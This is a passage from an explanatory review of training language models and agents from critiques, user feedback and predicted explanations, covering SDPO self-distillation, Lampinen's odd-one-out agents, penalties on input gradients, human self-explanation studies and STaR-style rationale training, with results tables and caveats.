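The learner in these experiments was Llama 3.1 8B, and the critic was a Qwen3 model about 30 times larger. The main baseline was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to a question and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group's average. The two-turn version also gave the model critiques and rewarded its revisions, but it had no special objective for teaching the model to apply what it learned from the critiques to its first attempts.

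The table shows scores for first attempts, made without a critique. The scores are percentages for the puzzles and mathematics, and ratings from 1 to 10 for writing.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
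| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat GRPO on every test, but the large gains are on puzzles whose test cases came from the same generator as the training cases. The gains are much smaller in maths, where the training problems came from a different collection (DeepMath) than the two test sets.

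WritingBench is the closest thing to an out-of-distribution test, because the model trained only on LitBench's stories and WritingBench covers fields such as law, finance and marketing. Self-distillation beat two-turn GRPO by 2.39 marks on stories but only 0.42 on WritingBench, and critique prediction beat it by 1.99 on stories and 0.10 on WritingBench. So some of the benefit carried over to other kinds of writing, but WritingBench isn't designed to separate confounded features.

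The results are harder to interpret because the critic is larger than the model being trained. In one published example, from the grid puzzle Shortest Path, the critique lists every cell on a route to the destination. In another, it gives the correct sum that the model had failed to compute. None of the baselines trained the small model on the large model's own answers, so some of the gain may come from access to a stronger model rather than from criticism. The content of the critiques did matter, however, because self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced them with a bare statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect.

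### The same model as student and teacher

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), which trains a model on feedback without needing a revised answer. The model answers a question, and SDPO then calculates how likely the same model would have been to write each token of that answer if it had seen the feedback in advance. The model acts as the student without the feedback and as the teacher with it.

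Suppose the model has to write a function that returns an average, and produces

`def average(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)`

A test runs it on an empty list, and Python reports "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero". The model now reads the question together with this message and scores its original code again. With invented probabilities, the result might look like this:

| Possible token | Student | Teacher | Logarithm of teacher/student |
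|---|---|---|---|
| "average", as the function's name | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "return", straight after the function's first line | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| "if", in the same place | 0.05 | 0.60 | +2.48 |

The last column shows each token's advantage. Training leaves the probability of the name unchanged, makes an immediate "return" less likely, and makes "if" more likely, since "if" could begin a check for an empty list. Training can raise the probability of "if" even though the student never wrote it, because the method compares the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each position, as well as that of the token the student chose.

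GRPO would assign credit much more coarsely. If one of four attempts passed the tests, the average reward would be 0.25, and every token of this failed attempt, including the function's name and the correct formula, would get the same advantage of −0.25. If all four attempts failed, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

For a question x, an answer y and feedback f, SDPO minimises

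Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) ),

where y_<t is the part of the answer before token t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is 0 when they are equal. The researchers treat the teacher as fixed during each update. Otherwise, training could shrink the gap by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

The teacher still has to improve slowly over the whole run. When it copied the student's latest weights, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy on coding problems was 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.6% with a teacher that could improve but was held close to its starting point.

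### Results on code and science

Hübotter and colleagues ran their main test on 131 programming-contest problems with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

Error messages account for only part of this gain. SDPO also showed the teacher a correct solution if the model had found one in another attempt. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own solutions alone and 48.3% with both.

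Assigning credit to each token accounts for another part of SDPO's gain over GRPO. When the researchers averaged the token advantages into one number per answer, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less. Larger models gained more from SDPO, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worse with it than with GRPO, presumably because it was poor at finding its own mistakes.

SDPO can also work on a single problem that the model almost never solves, updating the weights after each batch of failures. On nine very hard problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model succeeded in 41.5% of runs, and keeping the feedback in a long conversation succeeded in 35.6%. The teacher could rarely solve these problems at the start, but its judgements about individual tokens were still good enough to guide the search.

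None of this tests the model on unfamiliar problems. For the main coding experiment, the paper describes training on a random half of each problem's unit tests and evaluating on all of them, with no split between problems. The science and tool-use experiments did hold out questions, but these came from the same sources as the training questions. The feedback in those experiments was always a successful attempt, never an error message or a critique. Average accuracy was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO, although GRPO did better in biology.

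The researchers tested the coding model on unrelated tasks to see what it had forgotten. Its average score on four measures of instruction-following, writing and knowledge fell less after SDPO (from 43.5 to 42.4) than after GRPO (to 41.8). These tests don't measure whether the lessons from error messages carry over to new kinds of programming.

### Critiques that follow the model's own steps

The teacher's judgement of each token depends on how the feedback is written. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared two kinds of feedback for a small Qwen3 model learning mathematics. The teacher saw either a complete reference solution or a critique from a larger model. The critique copied the learner's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there.

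With a reference solution, the teacher tended to penalise the whole answer, even when it was correct, because the reference used different wording or a different method. With the step-by-step critique, the strong penalties began at the mistake. For this to work, the critique had to repeat the correct steps. If it only said that a step was correct, the teacher shifted towards other wordings and penalised the step anyway.

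| Training signal | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, right or wrong only | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The ranking fits the theoretical result that locating and correcting an error can teach a lot, but the experiment is weak evidence. It used 30 test problems, so the difference between 43.3% and 56.7% is four problems. The researchers also picked the best stage of training separately for each score, using the same 30 problems, which inflates every method's results.

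### Learning from users' replies

Most language model users complain, ask for changes and report errors, but never write a formal critique. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO to these replies. The teacher's prompt contains the conversation so far and the user's next message, with a note describing it as a future message that should guide the answer.

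In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies with a full sentence, and the user reminds it of the instruction. After seeing this complaint, the model gives the unnecessary words a lower probability, so training discourages them. Nobody has to label the answer as bad or write a better one.

The researchers trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations in WildFeedback. This dataset contains roughly 3% of a larger collection, WildChat, selected because users gave some sign of what they thought. The researchers also trained one model on a random sample from WildChat.

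| Test | Qwen3-8B before training | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Gains were modest for most models. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and code. Ordinary fine-tuning on the recorded answers, which came from older OpenAI models, cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from copying those answers.

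The benchmarks are separate from the conversations, so the improvements did extend beyond the training data. But the benchmarks are broad tests of ordinary requests, which the conversations also contain. The results therefore don't show whether a complaint about one kind of task improves the model's behaviour on a systematically different kind.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained a model to suit one simulated user, who preferred short, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. The trained model's summaries fit those preferences better than the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. The model also reversed its behaviour when the user's preferences were reversed. Another language model played the user and judged the results, so real users may be harder to learn from.

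### When the critic is gone

A model may learn to use a critic's help without learning to do the task without it. Song and colleagues also scored the models after one round of critique, so this is easy to check in their results.

| Method | Shortest Path, alone | Shortest Path, after critique | MATH500, alone | MATH500, after critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, two turns | 38.4% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 74.1% |
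| Self-distillation | 83.0% | 89.2% | 59.8% | 76.5% |
| Critique prediction | 90.5% | 97.6% | 63.6% | 79.3% |

On the grid puzzle, two-turn GRPO mainly taught the model to follow the critic, and most of its gain disappeared without one. Both new methods closed most of the gap between scores with and without a critique. They did not do so in mathematics, where the critique still raised scores by about 16 points under all three methods, possibly because a critique of a maths solution often corrects a mistake specific to that solution, which helps little with the next problem.

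Revised answers can also contain traces of a critique that later readers will never see. Song and colleagues instruct the model not to mention the critique or its earlier attempt, so that the answer makes sense on its own. This removes phrases such as "as the critique points out", but not the critique's influence. In one published example, a logic puzzle, the model first trusts a character without proof, and the critique identifies this mistake. The revision avoids the mistake but spends 14 steps discussing how one might test the characters' statements, without testing them, before giving the correct solution. Because the reward depends on the final answer, training reinforces this empty reasoning along with the correct solution.

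*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, uses "leakage" to mean shortcuts that a student learns from the teacher's extra information but can't use at test time. According to *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026), complete reference solutions are particularly risky because the teacher's choices may depend on details of the reference that the student can't work out from the question. The paper proposes giving the teacher a structured outline of how to solve the problem instead.

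Loss of diversity, which makes a model less likely to improve on its first idea, is easier to measure. When Hübotter and colleagues included the student's failed attempt in the teacher's prompt, the teacher's new programs produced the same test output as that attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% without it. The trained student's choices also became less varied. Their entropy (a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the options) fell from 0.38 to 0.23, and accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

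Wrong critiques do more harm in some methods than in others. In Song and colleagues' self-distillation, a separate reward checks the revision, so if a bad critique leads to a wrong answer, training doesn't reinforce that answer. The method for user replies has no such check. It moves the model towards what the model would have written after reading the reply, even if the user was mistaken. If a user thanks the model for a wrong answer, training can strengthen the error, as with the polite owner. Replies that changed the subject usually had almost no effect, but they sometimes slightly reinforced the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, since the method cannot distinguish sincere feedback from manipulation.

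Later experiments cast doubt on how much of the reported improvement comes from the feedback. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested SDPO, and a related method in which the teacher sees correct solutions, on code, science, tool use and mathematics. The gains did not consistently extend to unseen problems. They attribute the gains largely to overfitting and to the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had, rather than to effective use of the teacher's extra information.

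Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found an example of such a transfer in Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first (thinking mode). The largest gains came when a teacher in thinking mode trained a student that answered directly, and a teacher that saw only the problem often did as well as one that also saw the worked solution, or better. Kara and Ersoy used the same pairing, so part of their lead over GRPO may come from the pairing rather than the critiques. The pairing can't explain the difference between their two kinds of feedback, since both used it.

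Developers also cannot rely on the training signal to detect problems. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared ten models and found that changes in the gap between student and teacher during training did not track later performance. Adhinarta and colleagues did not retest Song and colleagues' methods, which still show their clearest advantage on puzzles from the generator that produced the training data.

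## Training agents to predict explanations

Song and colleagues trained a language model to predict critiques, hoping this would improve its answers. In 2022, Lampinen and colleagues had tried a similar idea on game-playing agents that started with no knowledge of language. The researchers built the games themselves, so they could control which features occurred together and test whether explanations change which feature an agent relies on.

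### The odd-one-out task

The agent enters a room with four objects and has to pick the odd one out. In the two-dimensional version, the objects vary in colour, shape, texture and position, and the agent chooses one by walking onto it. A correct choice earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0.

Only one of the four objects is unique, and only in one respect. If one object is green and the rest are purple, the shapes, textures and positions all come in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. An agent that looked at only three of the objects might see one triangle and two pentagons and wrongly pick the triangle. The agent therefore has to compare all four objects in every respect.

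In the three-dimensional version, the objects vary in size instead of shape. The agent has a first-person view and often can't see all the objects at once, so it has to compare them from memory.

During training, a program writes two kinds of explanation:

- A *property explanation* describes the object next to the agent: "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner".
- A *reward explanation* follows the agent's choice. After a correct choice, it might be "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". After a wrong one, it lists the features that the chosen object shares with others.

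### Predicting explanations instead of reading them

The agent has a visual encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and a memory, which combines those numbers with earlier ones and with the last reward. Several small networks, called *heads*, use the memory's output. One chooses the next action, and another estimates future reward to help with training. In the two-dimensional game, a third head is trained to reconstruct the image. Lampinen and colleagues added a head that predicts the explanation.

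Leaving out the image reconstruction, training minimises

L = L_RL + λ · Σ_i −log p(e_i),

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, e_i is the i-th word of the program's explanation, and p(e_i) is the probability that the explanation head gives to that word. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. The weight λ was 0.033 in the basic tasks.

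Explanations can affect the agent's behaviour only through the encoder and memory, which all the heads share, because the agent never receives them as input and they don't specify which action to take. To predict the word "triangle", the encoder and memory have to preserve information about the object's shape, which the action head can then use. After training, the agent can act without explanations.

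### Learning features that reward alone did not teach

The table shows the percentage of correct choices at the end of training, averaged over several *seeds* (training runs with different random starting values).

| Version | Seeds | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 5 | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Three-dimensional | 3 | 92.7% | 29.5% |

In three dimensions, the agent without explanations did little better than picking at random, which would be right 25% of the time. In two dimensions, it learned to find objects in unusual positions and, less reliably, objects of unusual colours. It barely learned to find objects of unusual shape or texture.

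When the researchers simplified the game so that only position or colour could matter, agents learned equally fast with and without explanations. Explanations helped with features that agents were slow to discover for themselves. In two dimensions, agents could learn the task with either property explanations or reward explanations alone, but they learned faster with both. In three dimensions, property explanations helped more than reward explanations, possibly because they taught agents what to remember about objects no longer in view.

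These scores show that explanations made a hard task learnable. They come from episodes like those in training, so they don't measure how the agents would behave in unfamiliar situations.

### Choosing between confounded features

A second experiment did include an out-of-distribution test. In training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, and the other three matched each other, so an agent could earn the full reward by using any one of the three features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, a second had a unique shape, a third had a unique texture, and the fourth had no unique feature.

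The researchers trained some agents without explanations and others with explanations that covered only colour, only shape or only texture. Each condition had three seeds.

| Feature | Agents without explanations that chose by it | Agents with explanations about it that chose by it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

(The percentages are shares of choices, averaged over seeds.)

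Agents trained without explanations favoured colour, as Langosco and colleagues' maze agent did. Those trained to predict explanations mostly followed the feature they had learned to explain, although the rewards were the same in every condition and never favoured one feature over another.

The agents did need some variation in the training data to learn to distinguish colour from shape, because an object with a unique colour always had a unique shape too. The odd one out might be a red triangle in one episode and a red square in the next. If every red object had been a triangle, the word "red" could just as well have meant the shape. Hwang and colleagues' robots, which learned from choices and reasons, also needed varied training data to separate size from colour.

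### Learning to run experiments

In the hardest version of the task, the agent has to experiment to find out which feature matters. Each episode has four trials. The relevant feature (colour, shape or texture) stays the same within an episode but changes between episodes. In the first three trials, the agent has a magic wand that can change one feature of one object. No object is unique at the start of these trials, so the agent has to make one unique and pick it up. It earns a point only if that object is unique in the relevant feature.

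In the fourth trial, the wand doesn't work. One object has a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, and the right choice earns 10 points. Here is an episode in which colour is the relevant feature:

| Trial | What the agent does | Reward | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes one object's shape and picks it up | 0 | Shape is not the relevant feature |
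| 2 | Changes one object's texture and picks it up | 0 | Texture is not relevant either, so it must be colour |
| 3 | Changes one object's colour and picks it up | 1 | The result confirms colour |
| 4 | Picks the object with the unique colour | 10 | – |

This episode is easy because the objects start out alike, so the agent can pick up the one it changed. In a hard episode, the features start in pairs. If there are two red objects and two blue ones, turning a red object blue leaves the other red object unique, so the agent has to pick up that one.

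With explanations, agents made the right final choice in 96.9% of easy episodes and 90.5% of hard ones. Without them, they scored 24.0% and 24.6%, no better than chance. Each figure is an average over four seeds.

The reward explanations in this version named the relevant feature even after a wrong choice, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". The agent had to predict this text and never received it as input, so it could not read the answer from it. To predict the right feature, it had to remember which features it had changed and which changes had earned a reward. It needed the same information for its final choice, which may be why reward explanations were essential here. With property explanations alone, agents learned nothing on the hard levels.

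The agents learned a general procedure for finding the relevant feature. However, they practised all four trials during training, including the final one, so their success is not evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation.

### What the controls rule out

The benefit of explanations might come only from the extra training signal they provide. Lampinen and colleagues tested this and several other possibilities, mostly in the two-dimensional game with two or three random seeds.

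| Change | Result | What the result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction without explanations | 61.9% on the basic task and chance level on the experiments | Any detailed extra prediction task is enough |
| Explanations without image reconstruction | Agents still learned the basic task | Explanations work only in combination with reconstruction |
| Random explanations that needn't match the room | No benefit | Predicting any structured text is enough |
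| Explanations that fitted the room but ignored the agent's behaviour | Much slower learning on the basic task and none on the experiments | True facts about the room are always enough |
| Explanations as an input only | No benefit | Access to the text is enough |
| Practice at finding, say, the red object, in half of all episodes | No better than having no explanations | Any practice with the features is enough |

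Agents that had to predict the explanation did worse if they also received it as an input, likely because they could then copy the text without working out anything about the room.

The control that ignored behaviour is harder to interpret. On about 10% of steps, the program chose at random from all the explanations that could have occurred in that room. These explanations were less relevant to what the agent was doing, but also harder to predict, since nothing in the agent's experience determined which one would come up. The control therefore doesn't show which difference slowed learning.

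### Explanations written from the true rule

The program that generated the explanations had access to the rule of the game. In the basic task and the experiments, agents with explanations therefore had information about the rule that the other agents could get only by trial and error. The comparison shows that the agents could use this information. It does not show that they would do as well with a teacher who was unsure of the rule or wrong about it.

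The confounded experiment makes this doubt more serious. Colour, shape and texture all fitted the rewards equally well, and the agents followed whichever one the researchers had picked. A teacher who knows what matters could use this to prevent a mistake like CoinRun's, but a teacher with a false theory could cause one, and the rewards would not correct it as long as the features stayed confounded. If the charging robot's owner blames the kitchen when the real problem is the noise, training on the owner's explanations could teach the robot to avoid kitchens.

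The explanations also followed simple, fixed templates, and the agents practised on them many times because they had to learn the words and the task together. A person teaching the agent during training would have to supply an explanation nearly every time it approached an object. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people could annotate recordings of past behaviour instead. They also think predicting non-language labels might work as well if the labels captured the same structure. The experiments are therefore better evidence for training agents to predict the relevant features than for training them on ordinary speech.

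### Penalising the use of a feature

A teacher can also influence which feature a model uses by marking the ones it should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the training of image and text classifiers:

penalty = λ · Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )²

Here x_nd is input d of example n, such as the brightness of one pixel, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to class k. A_nd is 1 if someone has marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's output would change if the input changed slightly, so the term penalizes sensitivity to inputs marked as irrelevant. The later method *Masked IRL* does something similar for reward functions, but it changes the irrelevant inputs at random.

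Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small images that a model could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The model always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, the model switched to the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

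They also built a confound into MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each training image had a small grey patch in one corner whose shade depended on the digit, from 255 for a 0 down to 30 for a 9. In the test images, the shades were random. The model got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Penalising the model for using the patches raised its test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary MNIST.

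Choosing λ is difficult because developers normally pick the value that works best on held-out data, which has the same confound. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equally large.

If nobody knows which inputs to mark, the researchers suggest training a series of models and penalising each for relying on the inputs that earlier models used most. An expert can then choose among models that are accurate for different reasons. On the altered digits, the second model in the series matched the accuracy on ordinary MNIST.

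However, the penalty would not help much in the odd-one-out game. An object's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so marking pixels cannot train the agent to use shape and ignore colour. Predicting the word "triangle" can teach the agent about shape without anyone marking the pixels.

### Learning from someone else's experiments

The agents with the magic wand learned by trying things for themselves. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to experiment just by imitating recordings of an expert. Watching alone often cannot distinguish a cause from a correlation, but recordings of experiments show what happened when the expert changed something. An agent that learns the expert's procedure can later run its own experiments and act on the results.

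The first test used no explanations. In each episode, five variables, A to E, influenced each other in a new pattern. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but was the strongest influence on E in the test. The agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its behavior was also closer to the best strategy than to simple rules of thumb, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value.

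This generalisation depended on varied training data. The main experiment used 1,277 patterns of influence. With 428 patterns, the agent generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly. It also did much worse if it could watch the variables at test time but not change them.

The researchers then returned to the odd-one-out game with the magic wand, in which agents see images. Agents that imitated an expert and also predicted explanations learned the game and could handle new combinations of features. They also succeeded when all three features started in pairs, although at most two had done so in any training episode. Agents trained without explanations learned and generalised less well. Explanations seem to have been most useful when the agent had to find the relevant features in an image, rather than observing five variables directly as in the earlier experiment.

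The confounded experiment gave the same result as in 2022. Agents that only imitated an expert also based their choices on the feature in their explanations once the features were no longer correlated.

### Explanations in a language model's prompt

The same researchers adapted the game to text for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four example games in which an expert tested colour, then shape, then texture. The relevant feature in these examples was always one of two, such as colour or shape, and in the test game it was the third. The model therefore had to discover, for instance, that texture mattered after seeing only examples in which testing texture earned nothing.

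In some prompts, each experiment came with an explanation, such as "The rewarding dimension must not be color", and the final choice came with a line of reasoning. The model then wrote its own explanations and reasoning during the test game. Without explanations or reasoning, it had some success with the two features from the examples but did not generalise to the third. Either one alone improved its results, and the combination was the most reliable. The model still did far better than chance when the final trial included an unexpected fourth object.

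The examples had to show the whole procedure. When the expert stopped experimenting as soon as it found the relevant feature, the examples for the texture test never showed it trying texture, and the model did drastically worse on that test.

These results differ from those of the 2022 agents, which gained nothing from receiving explanations as an input. Chinchilla had already learned what the words meant, so it could use an explanation without first learning to interpret it. But it also wrote down its conclusions after each experiment, and the tests don't separate the benefit of these notes from that of the expert's explanations. Chinchilla dates from 2022, and newer models may generalise in this game without notes or explanations.

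### Where explanations did not help

Two earlier papers give reasons for caution. In *Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations*, Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues (2020) taught a program to play a two-player arithmetic game. The teacher's explanations compared its move with up to three alternatives and gave the difference in reward. The researchers expected a learner given both explanations and demonstrations to need the fewest examples.

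Across 100 runs in each condition, the learner given only explanations needed the fewest examples to win most of its games. Adding demonstrations did not help, and Tulli and colleagues concluded that the data did not confirm their hypothesis. The result is more mixed than Lampinen and colleagues suggest when they cite the study as a case in which explanations brought no benefit.

The study is also a weak test of predicting explanations. The explanations were numbers rather than text, and the learner used them as extra experience without having to predict them. The learner stored a separate value for every action in every situation, so it had no shared memory that an explanation could improve.

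The evidence on language tasks is less encouraging. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) reviewed four papers that trained models to produce people's explanations as well as the answers. None found that this made the answers more accurate, although the models could learn to write coherent explanations.

One likely reason is that the models had already learned what the explanations would have taught them. In one dataset, a model is given a description of a baby playing with a guitar and has to judge whether it implies that the baby is blonde. The human explanation is "Not all babies are blonde." A model trained on large amounts of text has probably learned this from that text, whereas the odd-one-out agents had to learn about shape and texture from scratch. A change in which feature a model relies on could also not show up in ordinary accuracy scores.

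Hase and Bansal's own experiments used explanations as inputs. For each new question, their system searched for explanations of similar training examples and added them to the model's input. On three existing datasets, this made no statistically significant difference. With all the training data, for example, accuracy on the dataset with the blonde baby was 91.4% with explanations and 91.1% without.

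The system did much better on an artificial task in which the explanations contained information that was hard to find elsewhere. The model received a row of numbers and had to decide, for instance, whether it contained more 80s than 40s. The explanation listed two pairs of numbers, and a code in the row showed which pair to compare. With explanations for 5,000 training examples, accuracy exceeded 98%. Without explanations, accuracy was about 62% with 5,000 examples and 87% with 50,000.

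But the explanations failed when the features were confounded. When comparing either pair always gave the same answer in training, the model scored about 75% on a test in which the pairs disagreed half the time. It would score roughly the same by mixing the two comparisons, which gives the right answer whenever the pairs agree and half the time when they don't. Adding only the right pair of numbers to the end of the row didn't help, even without the confound, because the model treated them as ordinary inputs and not as the hint a person would see.

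This seems to contradict the odd-one-out results, where explanations determined which of the confounded features the agents used. The difference may be that Hase and Bansal's model could ignore an explanation it didn't need to answer correctly. The odd-one-out agents had a separate penalty for failing to predict the explanations, so they had to learn about the explained feature even when the reward didn't require it.

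### Robots that explain what they don't know

More recent methods include Song and colleagues' critique prediction, the closest equivalent to explanation prediction for language models, and Hwang and colleagues' use of reasons to restrict a learned reward function. In both, the teacher has to decide what to comment on and may not know which features are confounded in the training data.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot gives the explanation instead of the person. It says in ordinary language which feature of its learned reward function it is unsure about, then asks the person for demonstrations. The user study compares this with asking for demonstrations without any context and with asking after the robot shows how it would behave under its current reward function. The hypothesis is that an explanation leads people to give demonstrations that correct the reward function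 better.

The charging robot, for example, could say that it can't tell whether the owner objects to the kitchen or to being near people. The owner could then show it what to do when the kitchen is empty and the family is in the living room. The owner wouldn't have to guess which features are confounded, but the robot can ask only about features it already represents. If it didn't represent noise, it could not ask whether the charger was too loud.

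## Training on explanations the model writes itself

A program with access to the game's rules wrote the explanations for the odd-one-out agents. A model that writes its own explanations has no such source and can use only its training examples, their answers and what it has already learned. Psychologists have studied the same situation in people and found that they often learn more from material when they explain it to themselves.

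### People who explain to themselves

Chi and colleagues documented this *self-explanation effect* in 1994 with people learning from biology texts. Other studies have found it in physics problem-solving and in children's understanding of number. *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010) reports that the benefit is largest on problems that go beyond the material studied.

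To find out why, they had 150 people study eight pictures of robots, each labelled "glorp" or "drent". Body shape predicted the label for six of the eight. The feet predicted all eight, but no two robots had the same feet, so people had to notice that every glorp had pointy feet and every drent had flat ones. Participants had 50 seconds per robot, during which half typed an explanation of why it might belong to its type and the other half typed a description of it.

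Of the 75 people who explained, 26 found the foot rule and 14 used body shape instead, compared with 6 and 40 of the 75 who described. The explainers also did better on robots with entirely new feet, so more of them had learned "pointy" and not just a list of foot shapes. Attention to the feet can't account for the difference, because the describers mentioned feet more often. The describers also remembered most of the robots better.

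In a second experiment, Williams and Lombrozo had 120 people explain and 120 think aloud, after telling everyone that they would have to classify robots later. The foot rule was found by 48 of the explainers and 16 of those who thought aloud. They argue that explaining a case means showing that it fits a general pattern, so explainers search for the pattern that covers the most cases.

That habit can backfire. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) asked 240 people to sort ten vehicles into two made-up categories. Each vehicle had a unique colour, so people could learn the categories by memorising the colours. Each also had a feature that suited a cold or a warm climate, such as heavy insulation. For half the participants, climate predicted the category perfectly. For the rest, it was wrong for two of the ten vehicles, and the exceptions changed from round to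 round.

When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never sorted all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers were slightly faster when the pattern had no exceptions, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). In both conditions, the explainers knew the climate features better than the think-aloud group did, but they knew the colours less well.

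Williams and colleagues found the same problem when 164 people learned which of ten fictional individuals often gave to charity. The participants who explained made more errors than the others only when the patterns, which were based on age and personality, had exceptions. They were especially bad at the exceptions and still did worse on them than the others in the fifth and last round, after repeated corrections.

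People could find an exact general rule for the robots, but for the vehicles they had only ten unrelated colours. So explaining seems to help when people can find a better rule, and to hurt when they have to learn the cases one by one. It doesn't obviously help with confounded features, since "reach the coin" and "move right" fit every CoinRun training level equally well.

### Keeping the explanations that end in right answers

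In 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues turned self-explanation into a training procedure for language models called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner):

1. The model writes a line of reasoning, or *rationale*, and an answer for each training question.
2. A program compares the answers with the answer key and keeps the rationales that ended in the right one.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer and writes a new rationale that leads to it.
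4. The researchers fine-tune the model to produce the surviving rationales and answers from the questions alone, then start again with the improved model.

The only outside information is the answer key, which does not cover the reasoning. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. This gives the right answer, 1/4, so the program keeps the rationale. The same trick works for 19/95 and 26/65. Training on these fractions will make the model more likely to use the trick, and given 12/24, it will cross out the twos and answer 1/4 instead of 1/2. Crossing out digits and dividing properly are confounded in the training questions because both give the right answers, so a filter on answers cannot separate them.

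Bad rationales pass the filter more often when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40 of 100 yes/no questions and guesses on the other 60, inventing a reason each time. About 30 of the guesses will be right, so 30 of the 70 rationales that pass, or 43%, are bad. If each guess had only a 1% chance of being right, about 1.5% of the passing rationales would be bad. The model judges that reached correct verdicts through flawed critiques had the same problem, since they had only two options.

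Step 3 makes the filter weaker still, because a model that has read the answer can attach it to the end of any rationale.

### Learning from problems the model cannot solve

Step 3 is also what allows a model to learn from problems that are beyond it. GRPO gets no useful signal from such a problem if every attempt fails. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, address this by having the model explain the known answer a* to a question q:

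c̃ ~ π(c | q, a*).

Here c is a rationale, and c̃ is one that the model writes after seeing the answer. One version of the method adds the term

β · log π(c̃, a* | q)

to the GRPO objective, where β sets its weight. The term raises the probability that the model will produce this explanation and answer from the question alone. Once the model starts to solve such problems, GRPO can reward its successful attempts in the usual way.

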